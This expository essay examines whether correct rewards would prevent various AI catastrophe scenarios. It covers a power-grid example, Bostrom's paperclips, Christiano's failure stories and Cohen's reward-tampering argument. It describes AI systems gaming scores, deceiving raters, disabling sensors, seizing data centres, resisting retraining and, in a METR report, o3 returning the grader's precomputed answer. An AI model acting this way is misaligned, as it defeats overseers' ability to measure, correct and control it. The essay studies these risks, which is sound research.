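# Which catastrophic AI scenarios depend on misspecified rewards and which do not

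## What does it mean for a catastrophe to depend on a misspecified reward?

Engineers train artificial intelligence (AI) systems using a score called the reward. A reward is misspecified when it ranks some behaviour higher than the people it should serve would want. Many accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe begin with a misspecified reward. Others begin with a system that learned the wrong goal from a sound reward, with people who use AI to do harm, or with competition that no single system controls. The difference matters in practice because better rewards can remove only the danger that comes from bad ones.

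Catastrophe here means human extinction, an irreversible collapse, or an irreversible loss of human control over the future. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats these as separate endpoints and points out that evidence for one step toward them does not automatically support the other steps. A system that blacks out a city causes severe harm, but far less than a catastrophe in this sense.

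### From reward to behaviour

A modern AI system is a neural network, a very large formula with up to trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers let the network act, score the result, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. They do not write its goals in by hand. The score can come from a written rule, an automatic test, a human rating, or a second model that imitates human raters. Whatever determines the score is part of the reward specification.

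*Threat Model Literature Review* (2022), a survey by members of the safety team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, contains a deliberately crude picture of the process. Start with random weights. Add a small random change. If the changed network does better on the training task, keep the change, and otherwise drop it. Repeat an enormous number of times. Real training replaces the blind guess with calculus. In one common family of methods, known as policy gradients, a single step looks like this:

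$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, R \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $s$ is the situation, and $a$ is the action the network took. The network gave that action probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction to move the weights to make the action more likely. The general step size is set by $\alpha$. A large positive reward $R$ produces a large step in that direction, and a negative reward produces a step in the opposite direction.

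So the reward multiplies an adjustment to the network. The network is changed only by the adjustments that the reward produced in situations that actually came up, and it never receives the reward's definition. Alex Turner, in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), notes that an engineer could overwrite the reward code after one update and restore it before the next without changing the trained network.

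*Outer vs inner misalignment* (Richard Ngo, 2022) defines a goal as a representation, inside the network, of some feature of outcomes that closely tracks how good the network estimates those outcomes to be. The goal is in the network's weights, whereas the reward is part of the training process, so a learned goal can differ from the reward. This is inner misalignment. The reward can also differ from what people want, and the system's behaviour can differ from what would best achieve its goal because it lacks some skill or fact.

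Ngo begins with a simple test for telling a misspecified reward from a goal that generalised wrongly, which is to train a system until it scores well, then observe it in a new environment without further training. The system may do what people want, or it may flounder, which is a failure of ability. If it competently does something undesirable that the original reward would still score highly, the reward was misspecified. If the original reward would score that behaviour badly, the goal generalised wrongly. As Ngo says, the test requires someone to apply the original reward to the new environment. That is easy for a program that has played Go against machines and now plays people. For a system that moves from a simulation to the real economy, there may be many reasonable ways to extend the original reward, which makes the two failures harder to tell apart.

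### The test

Ngo's solution is to ask what caused the misbehaviour. No training takes place in the new environment, so the score that the old reward would have given there cannot be the cause. The misbehaviour can only have come from the rewards given during training, together with the network's inductive biases, which are its built-in tendencies to generalise in some ways rather than others.

The same idea gives a test for any disaster story. We replace the reward with a correct one, keep the rest of the story fixed (the system's abilities, the training data, the people, the market), and ask whether the catastrophe still follows. The verdict is *prevented* if it does not follow and *not prevented* if it follows just as before. The verdict is *partly prevented* if a correct reward closes one route to the catastrophe but leaves another open, or helps only under a further condition that the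 story does not guarantee.

Even if a correct reward would have prevented a catastrophe, the misspecified reward may not be its only cause. A watchful engineer or a slower launch might also have prevented it. The test is hypothetical, so it doesn't require that anyone know how to build the correct reward.

### Correct where, and for whom

Supposing that the reward is correct is vague until somebody says where it is correct. On the modest reading, it is correct on the data used in training, meaning that it rewards exactly what a competent and well-motivated AI would do there. The DeepMind team used this standard, correct training feedback, in its classification. This standard applies only to outputs, so if a system with bad intentions behaves well in training to hide them, a high score for that behaviour still counts as correct feedback. Ngo expects the boundary between reward failures and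 other failures to move. Some speculative proposals would score a network's internal activity as well as its actions, and if they work, more failures will count as failures of the reward.

Under the demanding reading, the reward must be correct everywhere, including in situations that never came up in training. For many systems this extra correctness makes no difference, because a reward that is never given doesn't change the system's weights. It matters if training continues while the system is in use, if the system consults the reward when it chooses among plans, or if it has learned to pursue the reward itself. Even continued training has a limit, which Ngo takes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. If a system can set a disaster in motion in a few steps, for instance by disabling people's control over its training, even very good feedback arrives too late to prevent it.

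No physical reward could meet the demanding standard to the letter anyway. Turner argues that some device has to produce the number, and a system with enough options can always get a higher number by altering the device. Penalties for tampering do not help much, since they stop once the system controls the device, and the later gains swamp them. Ngo puts tampering in a category of its own. Under the test it falls on the side of the reward, because a score from a hijacked device is a wrong score, but that only makes a reward correct everywhere more of an idealisation. What engineers can hope for is closer to the modest reading. A later DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, concedes that overseers can judge only actions that the system produces within the range of situations covered by training. (AGI, artificial general intelligence,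 means roughly a system as able as skilled people across most tasks.)

Whether a reward is misspecified also depends on whose wishes it should match. The person or body that a system should serve is its principal, which could be the developer who trained it, the user who gives it orders, or humanity at large. Their wishes often agree, but where they conflict, a reward can be perfect for one and terrible for another. Calling a reward well or badly specified is therefore not very informative unless the principal is named.

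### One power grid, five failures

Suppose a utility trains an AI system to run the power grid of a region with five million people. The system decides which plants run, how much power each line carries, and which districts lose supply when power is short. In every version of this example, the region goes dark for weeks in winter and many people die. This harm is severe but falls short of a catastrophe. The example has the same structure as a catastrophic case and is easier to follow at this scale.

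In one version, the reward counts the outages that household meters report, and a meter without a data connection reports nothing. The system learns this during training, and afterwards it cuts the data link to any district that is about to fail. The engineers see no sign of the outages until it is too late to send crews. This is specification gaming, which means scoring well on a misspecified reward without doing what anyone intended. If the reward counted a silent meter as an outage, cutting the link would not improve the score, so correcting the reward would prevent the catastrophe.

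Now suppose the meters work and every training score is correct. In nearly all the training runs, full reserves of standby power and well-supplied homes went together, and the system learned to pursue full reserves. When a colder spell than any in the training data arrives, the system keeps the reserves full by cutting off homes. This is goal misgeneralisation, the competent pursuit of an unintended goal in a new situation. Correcting the training feedback would not help, because it was already correct. A reward that was correct in every situation would score the cut-offs as terrible, but that would help only if training continued during use and the crisis unfolded slowly enough for the penalties to change the system's behaviour. The utility should have trained the system on colder winters, but doing so would have changed the data while leaving the reward as it was.

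Shah and colleagues give another version, in which the system does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads it and burns it out. The reward and the goal are both fine, but the system lacks a fact that no reward contains, so a correctly specified reward does not prevent the accident. For such mistakes, they propose more capable systems, independent checks on the safety of each action, staged launches, and keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes.

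A control-room engineer with a grudge might also order the system to black out the region. If the reward correctly captures what the user wants, it should train the system to obey, so it does not prevent the blackout. If it correctly captures what the utility wants, it trains the system to refuse. This only partly prevents the catastrophe, because the engineer can disguise the order as maintenance, or steal a copy of the system and retrain it. Shah and colleagues note that further training can often remove a model's safeguards.

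In the last version, three utilities sell power in one market, each using a system whose reward is correct for its owner. Standby plants cost money, and a utility that keeps plenty of them loses customers to the other two. All three therefore cut back, and when the cold spell comes, the failure spreads across every border. None of the rewards is faulty if "correct" means correct for the owner. If all three rewards had been correct for humanity, the systems would have kept the reserves up, but only as long as the utilities didn't replace them with systems that kept fewer plants on standby.

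The two middle columns below take the utility that trained the system as principal. The last column shows where another choice changes the verdict.

| Failure | Correct training feedback | Reward correct everywhere | Another principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad reward | Prevented | Prevented | No change |
| Badly learned goal | Not prevented | Partly prevented, if training continues during use | No change |
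| Ignorant mistake | Not prevented | Not prevented | No change |
| Sabotage by a user | Partly prevented | Partly prevented | User: not prevented |
| Rival operators | Not prevented | Not prevented | Humanity, in all three systems: partly prevented |

### Two ways of sorting the scenarios

A threat model is a worked-out account of how harm could come about. DeepMind's *Threat Model Literature Review* sorts ten of them by technical cause and by the path from that cause to catastrophe. The technical cause is specification gaming, goal misgeneralisation or both. One path is power-seeking, in which a system with the wrong goal gains resources and influence because they help with almost any goal. The other is an interaction of many systems that people depend on heavily and cannot easily stop or leave. The threat models are named after their authors: Michael Cohen and colleagues, Joseph Carlsmith,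 Ajeya Cotra, Richard Ngo, Rohin Shah, Nate Soares, Evan Hubinger, Andrew Critch, and Paul Christiano, who has two.

| Path | Specification gaming | Both causes | Goal misgeneralisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | Cohen and colleagues | Carlsmith, Christiano (second story), Cotra, Ngo, Shah | Soares, Hubinger |
| Interaction of systems | Critch, Christiano (first story) | None found | None found |

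The team judged that the five threat models in the middle column would still hold with either cause removed, so correct rewards alone would not prevent them. The columns therefore can't be read as three threat models that correct rewards would prevent, two that they would not, and five in dispute. The team considered the empty cells gaps in the literature and said that it had not analysed the case of many systems very much.

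The bigger problem, which the team itself admits, is that its rule counts a failure as specification gaming if there was bad feedback on the training data. One bad score among a huge number is enough, even if that score probably made no difference. Because human raters make mistakes, the rule, taken strictly, would leave the right-hand column empty for almost any system that people have rated. The counterfactual test avoids this problem, because if the catastrophe would still follow with the one bad score corrected, it did not depend on the reward. Ngo suggests a finer measure, which is how much of the training reward someone would have to change to prevent the misbehaviour. If correcting a few scores would have been easy and had a large effect, the misbehaviour clearly depended on the reward.

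The 2022 table is designed to exclude disasters whose main source is a poor human decision about how to use AI. It also has no cell for a saboteur in the control room, a burnt-out line, or a race among systems whose rewards are all correctly specified. Three years later, Shah and colleagues covered a wider range of harms, which they divided into four areas of risk according to what drives the harm. In misuse, the user is the adversary and instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's intent. In misalignment, the AI is the adversary and knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. Mistakes are harms that the system did not foresee because the world is complex. Structural risks arise among many people, organisations and AI systems, and are driven by factors such as incentives and culture.

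Shah and colleagues say that their division of risks is not a categorisation, since the areas overlap and do not cover everything. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it steal its own weights, which is both misuse and misalignment. The division is meant to group risks that call for similar countermeasures, and it does that well. In October 2026, Sienicki and Sienicki drew similar lines, with a separate heading for organisational failure. They argue that the different pathways need not share causes or safeguards, and that misuse may begin with a system that works exactly as intended.

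For the question about rewards, though, the 2025 division is too coarse in one place. It defines "knowingly" so broadly that even an instinctive bias picked up in training qualifies, so a bad reward and a badly learned goal both count as misalignment. The 2022 table separates these two cases. The 2025 definition of structural risk is more useful because it contains its own counterfactual: changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented the harm. Whether changing every system at once would have prevented it remains open, as it did for the three utilities.

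### Is the line between reward and goal real?

All of this assumes that a fault in the reward differs from a fault in the learned goal. Alignment researchers have long called these outer and inner misalignment, and some have divided them further. The LessWrong forum post *a misalignment taxonomy* lists five kinds of inner misalignment and two of outer. But several prominent researchers think the distinction is artificial.

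In an interview that Turner quotes, Christiano doubts that anyone can look at a system and label one part of it outer and another inner. Christiano uses the terms for a particular plan for building safe AI: first find an objective that captures what people want, then build a system that has taken in that objective and pursues nothing else. Most systems are not built that way, so a catastrophe scenario involving one need not divide neatly into an outer failure and an inner failure. Turner also quotes Hubinger, who helped introduce the terms, conceding that those who framed the problem this way mistakenly assumed this plan was the right way to build an aligned system, and calling this "our biggest mistake".

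Turner rejects the plan itself. According to a 2023 notice of the essay from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Turner's objection to both steps is that they make the work much harder than it has to be or take for granted something they don't need. Turner compares a reward to a chisel. It shapes a network's habits of thought, and it doesn't have to resemble the desired result any more than a chisel has to resemble the statue. For example, someone teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws, even though that isn't the final goal. Turner adds that people do not live to maximise the reward signals in their own brains. A soldier who falls on a grenade to save friends acts on values that past rewards helped to form, but receives no reward for doing so.

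Turner is right about the mechanism because nothing in the update formula writes the meaning of the reward into the weights. The argument from human beings is weaker, and Turner treats it as only about one bit of evidence, enough to double the odds. But if a system did learn to chase its own score, which Turner thinks unlikely, the quality of the reward outside training would matter a great deal.

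If the objection is entirely right, a reward has no meaning beyond the scores it actually gave, and "correct everywhere" means nothing for a system that has finished training. The idea of correct training feedback still makes sense. Turner still holds that, other things equal, it is better to reward good acts and penalise bad ones, because the scores change what develops in the network. The test requires only that the scores have such a causal effect.

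The treat for lifted paws works even though it is incorrect by the strict standard, so the test can't require correct feedback. It has to be whether some other set of scores on the same training episodes, correct or not, would have produced a system without the behavior in question. Ngo's version already takes this form. It counts a misaligned goal as a failure of the reward to the extent that different training rewards could have prevented it, so the answer is a matter of degree.

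With the utility as principal, three of the grid's verdicts stay the same under the looser test. The bad reward is prevented, sabotage is partly prevented, and the race between operators is not prevented. The badly learned goal moves from not prevented to partly prevented. Suppose that in a few training runs the reserves ran down while the homes stayed warm. Correct feedback scores those runs as ordinary successes. Giving them ten times that score, far more than they deserve, might have taught the system to aim for warm homes instead of full reserves, but somebody would have had to know in advance which runs to single out. The ignorant mistake also becomes partly prevented. A reward that punished heavy loading far too harshly could have kept the weak line under its limit, but it would have wasted capacity on every sound line.

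## Which scenarios would correct rewards prevent?

Four well-known AI catastrophe scenarios seem to start with a bad reward: Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, two stories by Paul Christiano, and an argument by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne about an AI that takes over its own reward signal. Correct rewards would help with most of them, but not the last, in which everyone dies even though nobody ever gives a wrong reward.

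### Paperclips

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a well-meaning team that builds a superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field. The team makes a big mistake and gives it the top goal of making paperclips. Bostrom expects the first superintelligence to have no rival, so nobody can stop it. It turns the Earth, and then growing parts of space, into paperclip factories.

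An AI whose goal is to make paperclips has no reason to change that goal if it can see that a different one would lead to fewer paperclips. Asking for fewer paperclips doesn't obviously help either. Bostrom later pointed out that an AI told to make exactly one million can never be certain that it has made them, since its memory might be faulty, so it might keep checking and building equipment to check with.

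In this version of Bostrom's paperclip scenario, the disaster depends almost entirely on the reward. Bostrom writes as if designers install a goal directly, whereas engineers today only reward behaviour. The scenario still applies to a trained network if training gives the network the goal of maximising whatever the reward counts. Under that assumption, replacing the paperclip count with a correct reward would prevent the catastrophe.

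A correct reward would prevent the paperclip maximizer, the most famous illustration of a bad reward, only in the version where people reward the AI for making paperclips. The LessWrong wiki entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* credits the first mention of the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has since said that many readers took the wrong lesson from it. He meant a case in which people gave the AI some other goal, and its internal processes settled on something that looks arbitrary to a human, such as tiny molecular squiggles shaped like paperclips. Nobody rewarded paperclips in his version, so a better reward would not prevent it. Further training wouldn't help either, because a system that powerful would resist it.

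Bostrom also describes a subtler failure, in which a superintelligence creates a world that people today would call desirable but that has irreversibly lost something essential to human flourishing. A reward that perfectly matched people's present wishes would be high for that world. To prevent this failure, the reward would have to match what people would want if they understood the result. Such a reward would be hard to specify, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that designers' true preferences are too complex to codify exactly.

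### Getting what you measure

Christiano's "What failure looks like" (2019) describes a catastrophe with no single culprit. The first of its two parts starts with an example about persuasion. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, but quick trials can't settle whether Bob should vote for Alice, given the kind of society he wants. Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, so it makes people much better at reaching goals they can measure quickly and helps less with other goals.

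In this story, people give AI systems measurable stand-ins for what they want, such as profit instead of value to customers, or reported crime instead of actual crime. These proxy rewards work for a while. When one fails, for example because a company makes its profit by manipulating its customers, people notice and patch it. As the economy grows more complicated, the patching becomes too hard for human reasoning, so people hand it over to AI systems that also pursue something measurable. Eventually millions of systems with simple goals resist any large attempt at repair.

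In the scenario Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", people gradually lose the ability to steer society, and nobody can identify the day it went wrong. People do get richer for a time, and a country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily.

This is a catastrophe only if it is irreversible. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano argued that it would be, because people would have built a collective system much more powerful than themselves, and that system could clearly stop them from undoing it. He also said that almost all of the "people" (his quotation marks) doing anything in the world would not want the changes undone. Elsewhere he has named power-seeking by misaligned AI as the main thing that makes the problem permanent.

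That last point matters because DeepMind's *Threat Model Literature Review* deliberately analyses the story without power-seeking and finds it weaker. If no system is working against people and AI abilities never jump, people may keep making acceptable proxies. AI might also improve human reasoning enough to solve the problem without any special effort. The resulting society might also be little worse than one run for the benefit of shareholders and corrupt officials. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a LessWrong post, also doubts that the story is likely enough to worry about, though it calls none of its three objections decisive.

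The reply that society can keep repairing its measures is sound as long as people can still tell when a measure has failed and can fix it before the damage becomes permanent. The story rests on the assumption that both conditions eventually stop holding. It includes no explanation of when that would happen or why better tools wouldn't delay it indefinitely.

Correct rewards would prevent this catastrophe if they were correct for humanity as a whole. A system with such a reward would gain nothing by manipulating customers, so there would be no accumulated harm to undo. But engineers would have to get the feedback right at every retraining, because conditions in the scenario keep changing. If each reward were correct only for the company that owns the system, correct rewards would only partly prevent the catastrophe, since the owner may want the system to capture a regulator.

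### A world with nothing but good news

In Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), society does the repairs well. AI systems run factories, investment funds and weapons programmes, and people soon can't judge the designs these systems produce. They judge the results instead, such as the money in the account, the popularity of the product, or the safety of the city in a war game.

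Some systems go wrong, and engineers fix each problem in the obvious way. After a financial adviser puts its client into a Ponzi scheme, they add a large penalty for frauds that come to light months later. After a factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist, they make the corrected figures count when an audit is corrected. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as the messages coming out of it look fine, so engineers use enough cameras that if someone corrupts the link to one, a hundred others can see it.

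But all these repairs train the systems to avoid problems that somebody will eventually report. At first that is nearly the same as avoiding problems. Then machines build the sensors, the communication lines and the inspection systems, and people lose the ability to check any of them. Some AI watchdogs have learned to raise alarms and others to reassure, so people can no longer tell a real warning from a false one. Finally the machines disable the sensors faster than anyone can notice, seize the data centres, and permanently fill the training data with good news, so every measurement looks perfect. They stop or kill the people who try to intervene.

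Christiano doesn't offer this story as a forecast. In it, alignment is harder, society is more competent, and the outcome is worse than Christiano expects, with each assumption somewhere around the 10th to 20th percentile. In the comments under the 2019 story, Christiano described a median outcome in which people align AI well enough to avoid catastrophe.

The story is useful here because it rules out other possible causes. The systems generalise faithfully, in that they keep trying to make things look good to human judges with better and better instruments. Christiano insisted that each machine is misaligned by itself, rather than through an unlucky interaction with the others, because it looks for plans that people will approve of in hindsight. For instance, the machines that build sensor networks leave in weaknesses that an attacker can use, provided the attacker keeps things looking good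 to people.

Those weaknesses earned good scores, so some of the feedback was wrong, and correct feedback would have penalised them. But correct training feedback only partly prevents this catastrophe. As long as the sensors work, "no trouble" and "no reported trouble" fit the same data, so a network could learn to aim at "no reported trouble" even if every score it received was right. A reward that stayed correct after the sensors failed would prevent the catastrophe, provided the systems still aimed at what the reward favoured.

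### The box and the camera

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne base their argument on the ambiguity between the world and the measurement. Cohen and Hutter explain it for general readers in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*. In their example, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is, and the number is always accurate. An AI agent sees the number through a camera and acts to maximize its long-run reward.

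The agent has to work out where its reward comes from, and two hypotheses fit. On the distal hypothesis, $\mu_{dist}$, the reward equals the number on the box. On the proximal hypothesis, $\mu_{prox}$, the reward equals the number that reaches the camera. These two numbers have always been the same, so both hypotheses predict all the past data $D$ equally well, and the evidence leaves the odds between them where they started:

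$$\frac{P(\mu_{prox}\mid D)}{P(\mu_{dist}\mid D)}=\frac{P(\mu_{prox})}{P(\mu_{dist})}$$

More training of the same kind won't change that, but an experiment will. Suppose the box shows 0.6 and the agent holds a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If the distal hypothesis is right, the reward stays at 0.6 and the agent has lost only a little effort. If the proximal hypothesis is right, the reward rises to 1. It does rise to 1, because the reward reaches the agent through the camera, and from then on the agent works to control the camera's input.

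The agent's goal is to keep the camera registering a 1 forever, and it can always make that slightly more certain by guarding against asteroids, cosmic rays and people who might interfere. Each improvement takes energy. Cohen and Hutter conclude that people would die because they would lose a competition with a far more capable agent for all the energy on Earth.

The argument assumes an agent that plans over the long term in an environment it has to learn about, and it needs six more assumptions. In a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen gives deliberately optimistic estimates of how likely each is to fail among very advanced agents whose makers take no special care to avoid the problem.

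| Assumption about a sufficiently advanced agent | How it might fail | Chance that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| It guesses where reward comes from at least as well as a person would | It never tries to get reward at all | 10%, in at least 5% of agents |
| It weighs the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on them | Its makers keep it close to imitating people | 40%, in at least 40% of agents |
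| It has no strong built-in bias against the proximal hypothesis | It has only ever known a toy world, such as chess | 25%, in at least 35% of agents |
| It can test the two hypotheses cheaply | It cares only about the near future | 30%, in at least 30% of agents |
| If no theory rules out an achievement, an agent with enough options can probably manage it | Its makers seal it in a room with its operator | 15%, in at least 10% of agents |
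| It beats a weaker player at any game it is possible to win | No agent ever becomes that strong | 5%, in at least 1% of agents |

Cohen gives only a 10% chance that at least one assumption fails in every such agent. Cohen's probabilities for all the routes to survival, most of which involve people preventing anyone from running these agents, add up to at most 61%. That leaves at least a 39% chance that AI eventually causes an existential catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070.

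I would not rely on that figure, and neither would the DeepMind reviewers, who object that the argument assumes an agent that aims at reward. Alex Turner's doubts about systems pursuing their own scores apply here too. Cohen responds that an agent given fifty tries at each of a long series of unfamiliar video games has to find out what earns points and then do it. Having learned to pursue reward there, it would find the same strategy useful elsewhere. Cohen answers the objection that people don't live for their brains' reward signals by saying that people have innate drives as well as learned ones.

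The games show that a very capable agent can work out where reward comes from, but not that it must care about reward. One critic's counterexample is a monk who understands that narcotics would feel better than meditation and still doesn't want them. The whole argument depends on the assumption that the agent will care about reward. Whether it does is a question of what training puts into the network, and specifying the reward rule more carefully can't settle that.

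Correct rewards wouldn't prevent the catastrophe in the magic box scenario, because the agent was already trained on correct feedback. The box is right every time, and Cohen and Hutter stress that their argument doesn't require operators to give wrong rewards. DeepMind's review nevertheless classifies the scenario under specification gaming.

### Can a reward based on observations be correct everywhere?

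Cohen, like Turner, points out that an agent can interfere with whatever device applies the rule, whether an office button or a program watching video. This is true even of a better rule that also scores paper in front of the camera as bad.

A reader raised a more general version of the problem under the DeepMind team's 2022 summary of its review. Whatever gives the feedback sees the world through observations, and these leave out most of what is going on. Let $o(s)$ be what the overseer observes when the world is in state $s$, and let the reward $R$ depend only on that observation. If a good state and a terrible one look alike, they get the same score:

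$$o(s_{good})=o(s_{bad})\;\Rightarrow\; R(o(s_{good}))=R(o(s_{bad}))$$

A reward based on observations is always high for some ways of faking them, as well as for good behaviour. A reader asked whether anyone had defined correct feedback relative to what the AI is physically able to do. A satellite image is good evidence about a weak system, because the system can't fake it, but a stronger system needs stronger oversight.

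The reply from the DeepMind side conceded the point but argued that a physical process that gives the right reward in every possible situation is far too much to ask for. It proposed aiming instead for a reward signal that captures everything the AI itself knows. If the AI knows that the picture is fake, for example, the overseer should know it too.

That is a more sensible target, and it would cover the 2021 story, where the machines have accurate information about which sensors they have disabled. The target still has to be met before the system gains control of the device. So in Cohen's scenario, a reward that was correct everywhere would prevent the catastrophe, but no device could provide it.

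### Does a bad reward need a power-seeking AI?

In the same discussion, John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, and Rohin Shah of DeepMind disagreed about how a bad reward would lead to catastrophe. According to the review, the most likely route was an AI that deliberately deceives people in order to gain power. Wentworth found this needlessly complicated, because training on human ratings already rewards behaviour that fools the raters, even if the AI has no plan to gain power. Wentworth argued that if the simplest examples of specification gaming lead to catastrophe at all, they lead to a world where AI achieves what people measure rather than what they want, and that this scenario deserves more probability because it requires fewer assumptions.

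Shah answered that the story with the fewest assumptions is "doom happens", which isn't useful. A useful detail should cover much of the probability and suggest something to do. Shah guessed odds of about 20 to 1 (roughly 95%) that an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI would involve explicit deception. Explicit deception also suggests a remedy, because if the AI knows that its designers wouldn't want what it is doing, researchers can try to extract that knowledge without first writing down all of human values.

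Wentworth and Shah disagreed partly about what counts as deception. Wentworth expected training to select habits of thought that mislead people without the system having to think about misleading anyone, much as a person can sincerely believe a flattering account of their own conduct. Shah was willing to count any case in which the system computes some reason for preferring the deceptive action, whether or not that reason sounds like conscious thought. Wentworth doubted that even this would always happen, since a good heuristic rules out the honest action before the system considers it.

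Another participant asked whether deception alone is enough to cause a catastrophe. A language model that misleads everyone it talks to will affect a lot of people, but without some larger aim the harm seems to stop there. Wentworth answered that companies will let AI run much of the world because it is profitable. AIs that gain influence by deceiving people will tend to make more money, he argued, so the market will favour them whether or not any of them intends it.

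That answer keeps the path to catastrophe open, but attributes it partly to market selection. A market that keeps the most profitable systems selects among them after training, so a correct training reward doesn't stop it. Shah's odds concern whether the AI knowingly deceives people, which it can learn as easily from a bad reward as from a good one that generalised badly, so they don't show whether the reward was at fault. Christiano's influence-seeking story, the second part of "What failure looks like", combines both causes.

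### What gaming looks like now

Specification gaming is common in current systems and mostly mundane. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 gamed the scoring in about 30% of runs on one set of AI research tasks, and in under 1% of runs on a broader set of software tasks. METR thought the rates probably differed because the model could see the scoring code in the first set. In one run, o3 was asked to write a faster program, but the program it wrote looked up the answer the grader had already computed and returned that.

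Such a trick puts a wrong number in a table. Someone reads the record, throws out the run and fixes the test. The model had no control over anything that mattered, and it gained nothing that would make the next trick harder to catch. Cohen similarly argues that an AI that threatens everyone has to survive people's attempts to shut it off, which means taking over infrastructure. Cohen doesn't expect merely human-level AI to do that on its own.

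These cases confirm the first step of the scenarios, in which capable systems exploit a flawed score when they find one, but provide little evidence about the later steps. A falling rate of such exploits is also limited reassurance. In Christiano's 2021 story, the engineers fix every fraud they find and the reported rate drops almost to nothing, but the systems have learned to avoid only the frauds that somebody would find. An evaluator needs evidence that played no part in the training to distinguish this from real improvement.

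### Verdicts

In the table, humanity is the principal, and each scenario keeps its own assumptions about what its AI systems learn. The last column gives the main condition that each verdict depends on.

| Scenario | Correct training feedback | Reward correct everywhere | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips, Bostrom's version | Prevented | Prevented | The system wants what the reward counts |
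| Paperclips, Yudkowsky's version | Not prevented | Not prevented | The system can resist retraining |
| "What failure looks like", first part | Prevented | Prevented | Feedback stays correct at every retraining; with owners as principals, partly prevented |
| Christiano's 2021 story | Partly prevented | Prevented | The systems aim at real safety, not at clean reports |
| Cohen, Hutter and Osborne | Not prevented | Prevented | Only as an idealisation, since the agent can seize any real device |

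## Can a reward be specified well enough to prevent them?

The conclusions so far assume a correct reward and leave open whether anyone could write one. Writing it might just take a lot of work, or it might require more information than people could ever supply. Researchers have proved several theorems about this, but all of them concern simplified worlds, so how well they apply to real systems depends on their assumptions.

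### Leaving something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about $L$ features of the world but gives a machine a reward that mentions only $J$ of them, where $J<L$. A state of the world is a list of numbers $s=(s_1,\dots,s_L)$, one for each feature. The person's utility $U(s)$ rises with every feature. A cost $C(s)$ also rises with every feature, and only states with $C(s)\le 0$ are possible because resources are limited. The machine maximizes its proxy reward.

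Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer values four features: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the features can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designer rewards only revenue and engagement. The best split gives every feature a 5, for a total of 20. If no feature can go below zero, a system that maximises only revenue and engagement gives about 7.1 to each and nothing to the other two, and the total falls to 14.1.

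That is a loss, but hardly a catastrophe. The main theorem covers the cases in which the loss has no limit. It requires that for every level of utility $u$, the set

$$\{s : C(s)\le 0 \ \text{ and } \ U(s)\ge u\}$$

is compact. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Then, however low a level someone names, maximising any incomplete proxy eventually takes utility down to that level, provided that some omitted feature can fall far enough. The converse holds too, so the condition is exact. Diminishing returns are enough to satisfy it, along with some technical conditions: as any feature grows, the benefit of a little more of it, relative to the cost, has to shrink towards zero.

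The theorem assumes that something people value can get arbitrarily bad, and shows that maximising an incomplete reward leads to that outcome. It doesn't show whether things could get that bad when a real reward omits something people value.

The result also depends on the reward never changing and the machine being free to sacrifice whatever the reward omits. If the machine has to leave the omitted features as it found them, increasing a suitably chosen proxy makes the person better off. The person can also do well by regularly replacing the proxy with one that rewards the features that matter most at the time. For this to work, the machine must waste nothing and must change the world slowly compared with the person's reaction time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that it must not interfere with the person's ability to change the proxy. This is the condition that eventually fails in both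 of Christiano's stories.

### When one reward can stand in for another

A proxy can go wrong without leaving anything out, for instance by giving the right features the wrong weights. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, looked for proxies that are safe to optimise at all. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the true reward that a policy $\pi$ (a rule for choosing actions) can expect to collect in total, and $J_2(\pi)$ the proxy reward. They call the two rewards hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

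$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi').$$

In other words, some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

They illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the owner rewards only the attic, the robot will prefer cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, even though the two rooms are worth more. If the owner rewards the attic and the bedroom, the robot never prefers a worse result to a better one, so this reward is safe even though it leaves out the kitchen.

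It is safe, however, only if the robot must either always clean a room or never clean it. If the robot can also act at random, the proxy can favour the worse of two policies. Cleaning the attic half the time earns 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward, while always cleaning the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward.

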